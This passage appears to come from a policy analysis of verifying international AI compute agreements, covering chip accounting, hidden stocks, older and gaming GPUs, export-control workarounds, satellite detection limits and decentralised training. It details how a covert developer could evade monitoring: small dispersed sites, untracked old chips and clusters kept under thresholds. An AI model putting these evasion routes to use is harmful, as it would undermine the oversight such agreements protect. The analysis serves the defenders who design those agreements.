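Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into three groups. One group keeps monitored chips from forbidden use, another brings newly produced chips under monitoring, and the last finds chips held outside monitoring. The proposals focus mostly on monitored chips. But a developer who leaves the monitored channel needs either new chips that escaped tracking or old ones that nobody found, so displacement depends mainly on the other two groups.

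### Keeping monitored chips from forbidden use

Inspectors know where these chips are and have to establish what the chips are doing. External measurements, such as power consumption, are unlikely to settle this if a government is trying to mislead the inspectors.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller check, often called compute accounting. The operator declares every job the chips have run, including its code and data. Verifiers rerun a sample of these jobs on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they give the declared results. Sensors such as power meters provide an estimate of the chips' total work. If the declared jobs add up to that total, there was no capacity left for a secret one.

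A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at full speed for 30 days could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If an agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a gap of 4 percent between the declared work and the estimated total would be enough to hide a violation. If the evader spread the job over a year, 0.3 percent would be enough. But if the ban starts at 10^27 FLOP, the whole site would need more than three years to reach that limit, and much less precise meters would be enough. Idle time also gives an operator an innocent explanation for a gap. Baker and colleagues say that estimating how busy a given job should keep the chips is an unsolved research problem.

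Rerunning jobs is also difficult because neither government will want to hand its code to the other. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing special-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centres and building one data centre that both sides have checked, where computers could test the declarations without revealing their contents. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that evaders could get round devices in or beside the chips until research advances considerably. Of their six layers of verification, the three that need no new technology rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation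 and how loyal they are.

Inspectors could also restrict what the chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests letting groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. A slow connection is enough for running a finished model for users, which mostly involves sending text, but not for training one model across many groups, which requires constantly exchanging large updates to the model's weights. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see any code.

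Until better tools exist, the crude fallback is to shut hardware down. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives inspectors continuous access to the chips and requires operators to switch off any whose use the inspectors cannot verify. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this group of measures technically sufficient because an entire site can be shut down as a last resort. They do not consider legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, and a government that accepts inspectors may still refuse a shutdown.

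### Making new chips enter monitoring

New chips need chip accounting, which records each chip when it is made and tracks its location. According to *Mechanisms to Verify*, fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could register the chips there, track them through testing and packaging, and confirm their arrival at a declared data centre. They could later visit the data centre and ask to see a random sample of the registered chips.

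Suppose a data centre should hold 100,000 chips and the operator has diverted 1,000 of them. Inspectors who check 300 chips chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has diverted only 100, the chance falls to 26 percent. Sampling therefore deters large diversions better than small ones. To detect small ones, inspectors would also need cameras on the chips and controls at the exits.

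The draft treaty adds rules for the points where chips might leave the register. Owners must give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, because an owner could otherwise report chips as scrapped and use them elsewhere. Any plant that inspectors cannot track must stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also cap yearly production to keep a country from building up a large stock and then withdrawing.

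### Why the supply chain favours the defender

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculations, and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

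Tracking AI chips at the factory would make every channel that needs new chips harder to use, including channels the defender had not thought of. Defenders against spam and card fraud had no comparable advantage, because a fraudster needed only stolen card numbers and a spammer needed only accounts on another service. The closest parallel is the handful of banks that handled payments for most goods sold through spam.

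Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert plant could not make frontier AI chips today, because the plants that make them are too large and complex. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. But China has its own emerging supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. Inspectors would have to monitor it inside China and could not rely on foreign suppliers to cut it off.

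The advantage may also be temporary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which chip production is concentrated enough to govern is narrowing. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, by which time the concentration may have weakened. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this concentration to last for the coming years. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because counting chips as they leave a factory needs no new technology, and governments could start long before built-in meters were ready.

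Concentration helps much less once a chip has been sold. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Ansari points out that they provide no way to check who uses a chip after the sale. The draft treaty's appendix estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The range is so wide that it is only a rough guess, but even the lower end is a large number of chips.

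### Finding chips held outside monitoring

The search for hidden chips would probably start with paperwork. Suppose a chip-maker's records show that a company bought 5,000 chips, but the company declares only 3,000. If it says it sold the other 2,000, the buyer should have declared them, and if it says it scrapped them, it should be able to prove it with documents. If neither explanation holds up, investigators can interview the technicians who installed the chips and look for an undeclared site drawing about 2 megawatts. Inspectors then visit the most likely places.

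The draft treaty's appendix describes most of these methods and divides them by who is hiding the chips. When a private owner is hiding them, the government can use its police, its tax and sales records and its power to compel reports. It can also offer to buy the chips or house them cheaply at a monitored site. When the government itself is hiding them, other countries have to rely on satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at another country's request. Harack and colleagues say that methods needing no cooperation can show a state's activities in broad outline, such as its investment in computing and power, but reveal little about what its computers are doing.

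*Mechanisms to Verify* advises governments to focus more on chips than on data centres. More than 80 percent of data centre power goes to non-AI work, so a search for data centres would find mostly irrelevant sites, some of them running secret government networks. A country that already had the chips could probably also hide a site with 5,000 of them. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect detection of hidden capacity to be the first of their three groups to fail as the relevant clusters become smaller, because small sites resemble ordinary buildings.

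Finding hidden chips is easier in one way than catching spammers or dopers. If all new chips enter monitoring, the hidden stock cannot grow after the agreement takes effect and loses value as the chips age, so inspectors mainly have to find it once, at the start.

### How many existing chips anyone can trace

Estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, show how large that initial problem is. As Koopmanschap and Barten report the figures, the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips:

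| | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |

Epoch AI located only about 15 percent of the chips, or roughly 3 million. It looked only for sites large enough to confirm from public sources, such as permits and satellite images, so a government with access to sales records and intelligence should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a known company owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

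Concentrated chip ownership also helps. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so persuading or compelling these five American companies to declare their chips would bring most of the known stock into the register.

These figures are less reliable than an inventory because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* draws on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. The data start in 2022 and leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI also converts its ownership figures into H100-equivalents. If the 20.2 million is in H100-equivalents, it measures computing capacity rather than the number of physical chips.

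An inventory that missed only 1 percent of 20.2 million chips would leave out about 200,000, twice as many as in a cluster that analysts already consider very large. For the same reason, the draft treaty calls for governments to find existing chips as well as track new ones. The danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so it does not shrink just because new production makes them a smaller share of the total.

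### The limits in published proposals

Four of the eight proposals set numerical limits. They are the draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table uses figures compiled by Koopmanschap and Barten and converts speeds to H100s, counting each H100 as 10^15 FLOP/s.

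| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Cluster or speed that triggers registration or a licence | Speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | Not set |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
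| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

The strictest ban sets its compute limit a thousand times lower than the loosest. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art in 2025. The draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of them are free to download, so governments cannot withdraw them but might still prevent large modifications.

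How soon a developer could reach the ban on total compute without exceeding the speed limit depends on both limits. Under the draft treaty, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that need not be registered, could reach the banned amount in about two years. A developer computing just below the licensing speed would need about 32 years under Aguirre's proposal and more than 300 years under that of Miotti and colleagues. The draft treaty has by far the lowest registration limit, but an unregistered cluster could violate it soonest because its ban is also so low. All these times assume that the cluster works alone.

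Koopmanschap and Barten classify the proposals of Al Ramiah and Aguirre as having no measures for finding hidden chips. The proposals would have to rely on declarations and on tracking production, which is a weakness if a government already has undeclared chips when the agreement begins.

All these limits are proposals. In April 2026 Ansari described such international schemes as still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. The nearest things to government commitments are domestic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. It requires their developers to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but does not ban such training. An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report large training runs and cloud companies to report large clusters, but a new order revoked it in January 2025. Britain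 relies on agreements with developers to test their models before release. All three approaches depend on what companies choose or are obliged to report, and none includes an independent technical check on the compute they declare.

### Where coverage ends

Any compute verification agreement has to specify which chips count, how large a cluster can be before its owner must declare it, and which countries take part. An evader could look for ways around each of these limits.

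AI chips are hard to define. *Mechanisms to Verify* borrows the criteria in American export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centres. American officials have already had to revise these criteria once. The draft treaty accepts that no clear line separates AI chips from others. Its definition can include hardware that was not designed for AI but could be effectively repurposed, and it sets its limit by the combined capacity of a cluster. Like the general clauses in anti-doping rules, this wording does not help anyone find the hardware it covers. The draft requires factory tracking only for specialised AI chips, and members could trade other advanced chips among themselves without restriction. An evader might therefore try to build a cluster from older or general-purpose chips that nobody had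 tracked.

The draft's limit on cluster size also covers chips in different places if they work together or have fast enough connections. Its drafters chose 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because so few individuals own that many and partly because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find. Baker and colleagues consider only much larger projects, which use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train across many sites with little loss, and conclude that verification must reach small data centres too.

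The draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but its appendix has a slower timetable for small ones. Clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents must be registered on day 1, those of 1,000 by day 10, those of 100 by day 100, and those of 16 in the second year. Each deadline is close to the time a single cluster of that size would need to complete a banned training run. The timetable therefore makes sense if small clusters work separately, but an evader who could link many of them without much loss of speed could finish a banned run long before their registration was due.

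The draft begins with the United States and China and aims for every other country to join. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still rent chips in members' monitored data centres, but inspectors would have no right to see the chips that non-members already owned. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its status makes it difficult for it to sign as a state. The draft suggests following the model of nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Taiwan did not agree to something similar, the monitoring would not cover the most important point in the supply chain.

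## Older and general-purpose chips

Even if inspectors tracked every new AI chip from the factory, an evader could use untracked hardware. Older AI chips, gaming cards and ordinary server processors can all do the arithmetic of training, only more slowly. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to keep control of monitored chips even if dangerous training comes to need far less compute, but this expectation depends partly on setting aside older and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security. They leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of scope.

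### Why an agreement might not cover them

*Mechanisms to Verify* takes its criteria from American export controls, which rank chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,840. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scores 4,992, and its V100, from 2017, scores 2,000.

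According to Export Compliance Daily, the October 2023 version of the controls requires a licence for a data-centre chip that scores at least 4,800, or that scores at least 1,600 and has a high performance density (its score relative to its area). The A100 scores just above 4,800. The V100 scores well below that, and its chip is so large that its density is also low. An agreement that copied these definitions would let anyone collect V100s without declaring them.

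The draft treaty avoids this problem by limiting a cluster's combined speed. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to 51 A100s or 127 V100s, although inspectors would still have to find the chips.

Older chips also lack features that some proposals would use to control chips, such as reporting their location or shutting down unless an authority renews their licence. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that current chips lack these features too, and that makers can add them later only if a chip already has suitable firmware (built-in software). *Mechanisms to Verify* gives a more hopeful view of attaching a separate secure processor, in a tamper-proof case, to existing chips. One version could be ready in less than two years. This would help with old chips whose owners let inspectors in, but not with hidden ones.

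Many of these chips have already changed owners. Epoch AI's ownership data do not cover V100s and A100s sold before 2022. Gaming cards are even harder to count because ordinary shops sell them to millions of people.

Ordinary processors are becoming more useful for AI as well. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that designers are adding circuits to them that multiply and add matrices, the tables of numbers used in training. Moving data between a processor and a separate AI chip takes time, so doing some of the AI work on the processor can be faster. The added circuits mostly help with running finished models, but they make any definition based on the type of chip harder to maintain.

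### The price in chips, power and visibility

To complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 180 days, or about 15.6 million seconds, a developer's chips must do 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP of useful work per second. If they average 30 percent of their peak speed, the cluster needs a peak speed of about 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s, 16-bit) | Rated power | Chips needed | Power for the chips alone |
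|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 700 W | 2,200 | 1.5 MW |
| A100 | 312 | 400 W | 6,900 | 2.7 MW |
| V100 | 125 | 300 W | 17,000 | 5.1 MW |

The H100 and A100 speeds come from Rahman's figures, and the rest are Nvidia's ratings for its server versions. The gap widens if the developer can train in 8-bit floating point, because the H100 runs twice as fast in that format and the A100 and V100 don't support it. In that case, 1,100 H100s would be enough.

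Older chips can cost less to buy, even in the numbers this run would need. Rahman prices an A100 at $7,000 and an H100 at $25,000, so the chips would cost about $48 million with A100s and $54 million with H100s. Electricity adds little. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering the chips alone for 180 days would cost about $0.7 million with H100s and $2.2 million with V100s.

The larger costs are in buildings, servers and staff. Rahman cites a 54-day Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that recorded 419 hardware failures, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, the H100s in the table would have about one failure a day and the V100s about eight, and old chips probably fail more often. More repairs require more technicians, any of whom could become a whistleblower.

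A larger site is also easier to see. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s implies that servers and cooling add about 40 percent to the power of the chips. At that ratio, the H100 site would draw about 2.2 megawatts, the A100 site 3.9 and the V100 site 7.3. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones, and the V100 site comes closest to that size. It might also need cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts and would look out of place on such a small building.

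Using older chips partly undoes the concealment because they draw more power for the same run. The extra power helps inspectors most for runs between 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, and 10^26 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, the V100 site would draw only about 0.7 megawatts. At 10^26 FLOP, even the H100 site would draw about 22 megawatts, so satellites could find the site whichever chip the developer used.

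A patient evader could reduce the footprint by running fewer chips for longer. Rahman estimates that, at today's rate of progress, no run should last more than about four and a half months, because a later run on newer chips would overtake it. An agreement that slowed progress sharply would raise the limit to about two years, making slow training on old hardware more worthwhile. Over 740 days, about 4,200 V100s could finish the same 10^25 FLOP while drawing 1.25 megawatts, less than the H100s in the table.

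### Chips designed to fit under export limits

Nvidia designed around American export controls that defined restricted chips by fixed numbers. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of AI chips that scored at least 4,800 for computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second, according to *AI Export Controls*, a guide by the data-centre services company Introl. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100. A similar chip, the H800, replaced the H100.

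BIS closed this gap a year later, in October 2023, by dropping the link-speed test and adding the density limit. Officials said the density limit would also stop companies from buying and combining many smaller data-centre chips. Exporters had to notify BIS about certain chips just under the limit, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But buyers could still pool chips that fell under both limits, and Ansari notes that the controls give officials no way to prevent this.

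Nvidia also designed new products to fit the new limits. Its RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded the 4,800 limit, so it released a slower version, the RTX 4090D. US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day", quoted in PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia*. The 4090D still stayed on sale in China after the rules changed again in April 2024, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*.

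*The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes another data-centre chip, the H20, as powerful for inference, which means running a trained model. The limits did not measure inference performance, which mattered less when they were written. Developers now use inference to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so a good inference chip can also help to build a frontier model.

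Nvidia sold chips that the rules allowed, so none of this was evasion. It is better evidence about how rules define chips than about covert projects. An agreement that tracked production would prevent some of it, because inspectors would see each new design at the factory. But if the agreement defined a covered chip by a few fixed thresholds, chip-makers would again have a commercial reason to design chips just below them.

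### Gaming cards in AI work

The 2023 revision exempted many consumer chips. The fullest study of the gap this leaves is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, written before GPT-5's release in 2025. It found that Chinese users were probably already running small and medium-sized AI jobs on American gaming cards. Press reports described workshops refitting the cards for this purpose and resellers stockpiling them.

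IAPS then simulated how many cards a Chinese buyer could collect by 2035. A well-funded effort could build a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards. Better enforcement would cut the number by about two-thirds. IAPS got the largest stockpile by assuming almost unrestricted imports, which it thought implausible because the United States would react.

High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips. IAPS estimated that a data-centre chip would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. At a third of an H100's speed, the 10^25 FLOP run would take about 6,500 gaming cards. They would cost less than $16 million and draw about 2.9 megawatts at the RTX 4090's rated 450 watts. The cards have slower memory, their drivers' licence forbids data-centre use, and makers offer little support.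 IAPS thought a substantial engineering effort could deal with most of these problems.

Such a stockpile would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly, but not to keep up with the frontier. IAPS expected it to provide at most a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips, so Chinese developers would have little reason to use gaming cards if domestic production grew. Monitoring China's chip plants under an agreement would remove that alternative, so a covert project might have more reason to use gaming cards than the Chinese companies that IAPS studied did.

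### The rules in late 2026

American controls still depend on chip classifications, although they have begun to take totals into account. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau, and officials now review each application separately.

A broader rule, aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the capacity of about 750 H100s. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that share work over a network. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the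 operator starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced.

Counting totals makes it harder to avoid a limit by splitting a purchase. But the licence requirement still applies only to chips that the export lists define as advanced, which do not include the V100.

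### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq's secret nuclear programme used calutrons, an older technology that escaped controls designed for newer ones. American scientists developed calutrons during the Second World War to enrich uranium for the first atomic bombs. A strong magnet bends a beam of uranium atoms, and the lighter uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, curves more tightly than the heavier uranium-238 and lands in a separate collector. The process is slow and uses a lot of electricity, and the United States largely abandoned it for enrichment soon after the war because gaseous diffusion was cheaper.

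Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material it declared, but they saw only declared sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret, and calutrons became its main method. Its engineers could build much of the equipment themselves and buy other parts abroad, where few officials were watching for a technique they considered obsolete.

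After the Gulf War, a Security Council resolution obliged Iraq to disclose its nuclear activities. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers kept inspectors out of a military site while trucks drove away with calutron parts, which the inspectors photographed. Iraq admitted its enrichment programme the following month. It had enriched far less uranium than a bomb needs.

Gsponer and Hurni dispute part of this account in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, which is openly critical of Western governments. They write that Iraq's interest in calutrons became known in 1979 at CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva, and they question whether Western intelligence failed to detect such a large programme. If they are right, officials did not act on the warning signs they had, and better detection alone would not have been enough.

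The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. Countries can choose whether to accept it, but those that do must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more kinds of places at 24 hours' notice or less and take samples to look for traces of undeclared nuclear material.

The parallel with AI is strong in one respect. Iraq accepted an inefficient method because it could use it without being caught, and a government determined to train a forbidden model might accept thousands of old chips for the same reason. Iraq's plants were large, but their size did not expose them. Analysts can identify a project from its large buildings and heavy power use only if they know what to look for, so inspectors would need to learn to recognize a hall full of V100s as well as one full of H100s.

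The comparison with Iraq's calutrons has other limits. Iraq could build its own calutrons, but a covert project cannot easily make even old AI chips and must collect existing ones, which gives defenders a limited stock to look for. However, computation leaves no residue like the particles that inspectors can swab for after enrichment. Old chips also have many legitimate uses in universities, film studios and homes, so inspectors who found a room of old graphics cards would still have to work out what the owner did with them, whereas a calutron was strong evidence of a nuclear programme.

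### Counting memory as well as speed

A chip needs fast memory to hold the model it is training. An A100 has as much memory as an H100 but computes more slowly, so limits on computing speed allow more A100s than H100s. A cluster of 50 A100s stays under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents but has 4,000 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, more than three times the 1,280 gigabytes of 16 H100s. Rahman found that such a cluster was often the best choice for an evader who wanted to stay below the limit and link several sites.

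Rahman proposes that owners register any cluster with more speed or more high-bandwidth memory than 16 H100s. An unregistered cluster could then have at most 16 A100s, or 40 V100s of the 32-gigabyte version. Sixteen A100s working alone at full speed would need more than six years to reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold for the draft treaty's ban, while 50 would need about two. Rahman estimates that an evader linking many sites would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost roughly 50% more. He does not claim that the change would make evasion impossible.

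Rahman considers the burden low because research workstations with four to eight chips and typical AI servers with 640 gigabytes fall well below the memory limit. The burden may grow as chips gain memory, because owners of ever smaller clusters would have to register. Nine of Nvidia's newer GH200 chips, with 144 gigabytes each, would exceed the limit. Gaming cards use a different type of memory, so only the speed limit would apply to them.

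### Registering, buying back and waiting out the old stock

A chip register could cover older chips if governments made large owners, resellers and recyclers report what they hold, sell and scrap. Inspectors could start with cloud companies and universities, which are the easiest to identify. Rahman notes that developers can now mix different kinds of chips in one training run, so even a partial stock of unregistered old chips could add to the computing power an evader gets from newer ones.

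Governments could buy back old chips to reduce the supply available to covert buyers. At Rahman's price, 100,000 A100s would cost $700 million. An offer at the market price would mostly attract owners who were about to sell anyway, which is useful because their chips are the most likely to change hands unnoticed. But governments might have to keep paying as more chips came out of service, and their buying would push up the price. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests a cheaper approach for universities and small companies. Governments could offer them tax breaks to keep their chips in large data centres, or cheap shared computing so they didn't need their own.

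A register or a buy-back would do little about chips that a government had set aside before the agreement began. Those chips would wear out, but slowly. If chips in constant use failed at Meta's rate and none were repaired, the stock would shrink by about 16 percent a year. Rahman assumes that even under a strict agreement, better software would raise what a given amount of compute can achieve by 50 percent a year. On that assumption, the surviving chips could together do about 25 percent more each year. Old chips may fail faster than Meta's did, but an owner could make them last longer by storing them unused. Wear would therefore reduce what the stock can do only if the agreement also slowed research into more efficient training.

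### Objections on cost and privacy

The strongest objection to monitoring consumer chips is that it could burden ordinary users. If three high-end gaming cards count as one H100, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 48 cards, so a gaming café or a small animation studio might have to register. *Mechanisms to Verify* accepts that monitoring consumer hardware could infringe privacy, but expects the danger from forbidden AI work to outweigh such harms in most cases. It also argues that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone pooling consumer cards on a large scale, which weakens the case for monitoring individual owners.

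Drawing a better line between gaming cards and AI chips is hard. IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because chip designers could work around every technical definition it knew of. A definition strict enough to stop them could also restrict gaming cards.

Governments could instead put most of the burden on sellers. IAPS recommends that makers check their distributors, stop supporting cards that turn up in data centres, and distinguish gaming cards more clearly from AI chips. These checks would miss cards that evaders smuggled or bought one at a time, but someone collecting 6,500 cards would have to deal with sellers looking for bulk buyers. People buying a single card for a home computer would not have to register it.

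## Smaller and dispersed clusters

An evader who has collected enough chips, old or new, still has to house and power them. A single large site costs the least but is the easiest to find. The evader can instead divide the chips among many sites, each too small to stand out, and train one model across all of them. Slow connections between sites used to make this impractical, but developers have now trained a model with more than 70 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

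### How detection weakens as sites shrink

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it stands outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this equipment changes with the size of the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
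| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | No estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought the figure for the largest sites was probably too low because it missed many company-owned and Chinese ones.

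Cooling towers reveal a 10-megawatt site because its chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have cooling towers. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment is unremarkable. A 0.1-megawatt site looks like any small commercial building because it uses the same kind of air conditioning as 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

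The main test of this reasoning used a public program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were 20, a program that misses 14 percent of large sites would still have a 5 percent chance of detecting them all. Four small sites are also too few to measure a failure rate. A program that detects half of such sites would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

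Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis, that inspectors might find smaller sites with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

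Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding it, because someone must first choose which picture to examine. Epoch AI maps American data centres from public sources, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes its warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database. Epoch AI thinks that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute. Clymer's program began to fail at 10 megawatts. Public work on satellite monitoring has concentrated on the largest sites, as in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

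Other kinds of remote sensing have similar limits. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and a government can refuse permission to fly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests instruments that detect underground construction, as well as infrared images, since a data centre in constant use may stay at about the same temperature day and night. It also warns that satellite pictures are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings.

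A data centre's steady demand shows up in electricity records, but cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories have the same pattern. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137. Inspectors would also need the cooperation of the electricity companies, which a government hiding a site would not allow. A site drawing 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million customers, inspectors would have to visit 10,000 buildings unnecessarily.

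### Training one model on separate sites

In the simplest form of decentralised training, every site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. The sites then average their changes, so all copies are identical again. In an ordinary data centre, chips do this after every batch of data, which requires very fast connections.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take if sites did the same over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second. For a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days. The run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

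Researchers have shortened the time sites spend exchanging updates in two ways. In a 2023 method called DiLoCo, each site takes many training steps alone before combining its changes with those from other sites. In tests, sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also compress what they send by rounding the numbers and leaving out the smallest changes. Each site records what it left out and adds it to a later exchange, so little is permanently lost.

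Both methods reduce communication but use compute less efficiently. Copies that train alone on different data drift apart, and averaging them wastes part of their progress. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one central site, though Epoch AI itself calls this calculation naive. A site that holds a full copy can also train only a model that fits in its chips' memory, and sites that each hold part of a model have to exchange data much more often.

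*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "decentralised" only for community projects that no central body coordinates. It calls training "distributed" when one organisation runs it across several sites, as OpenAI and Google already do with some of their largest models. A covert project would be distributed, since one government or company would direct it, but it would use the same methods as a decentralised one.

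Large companies can avoid most of the loss by buying faster connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run that draws 10 gigawatts across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centres and at most 5 percent to the training time. It would not conceal the project, because even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts.

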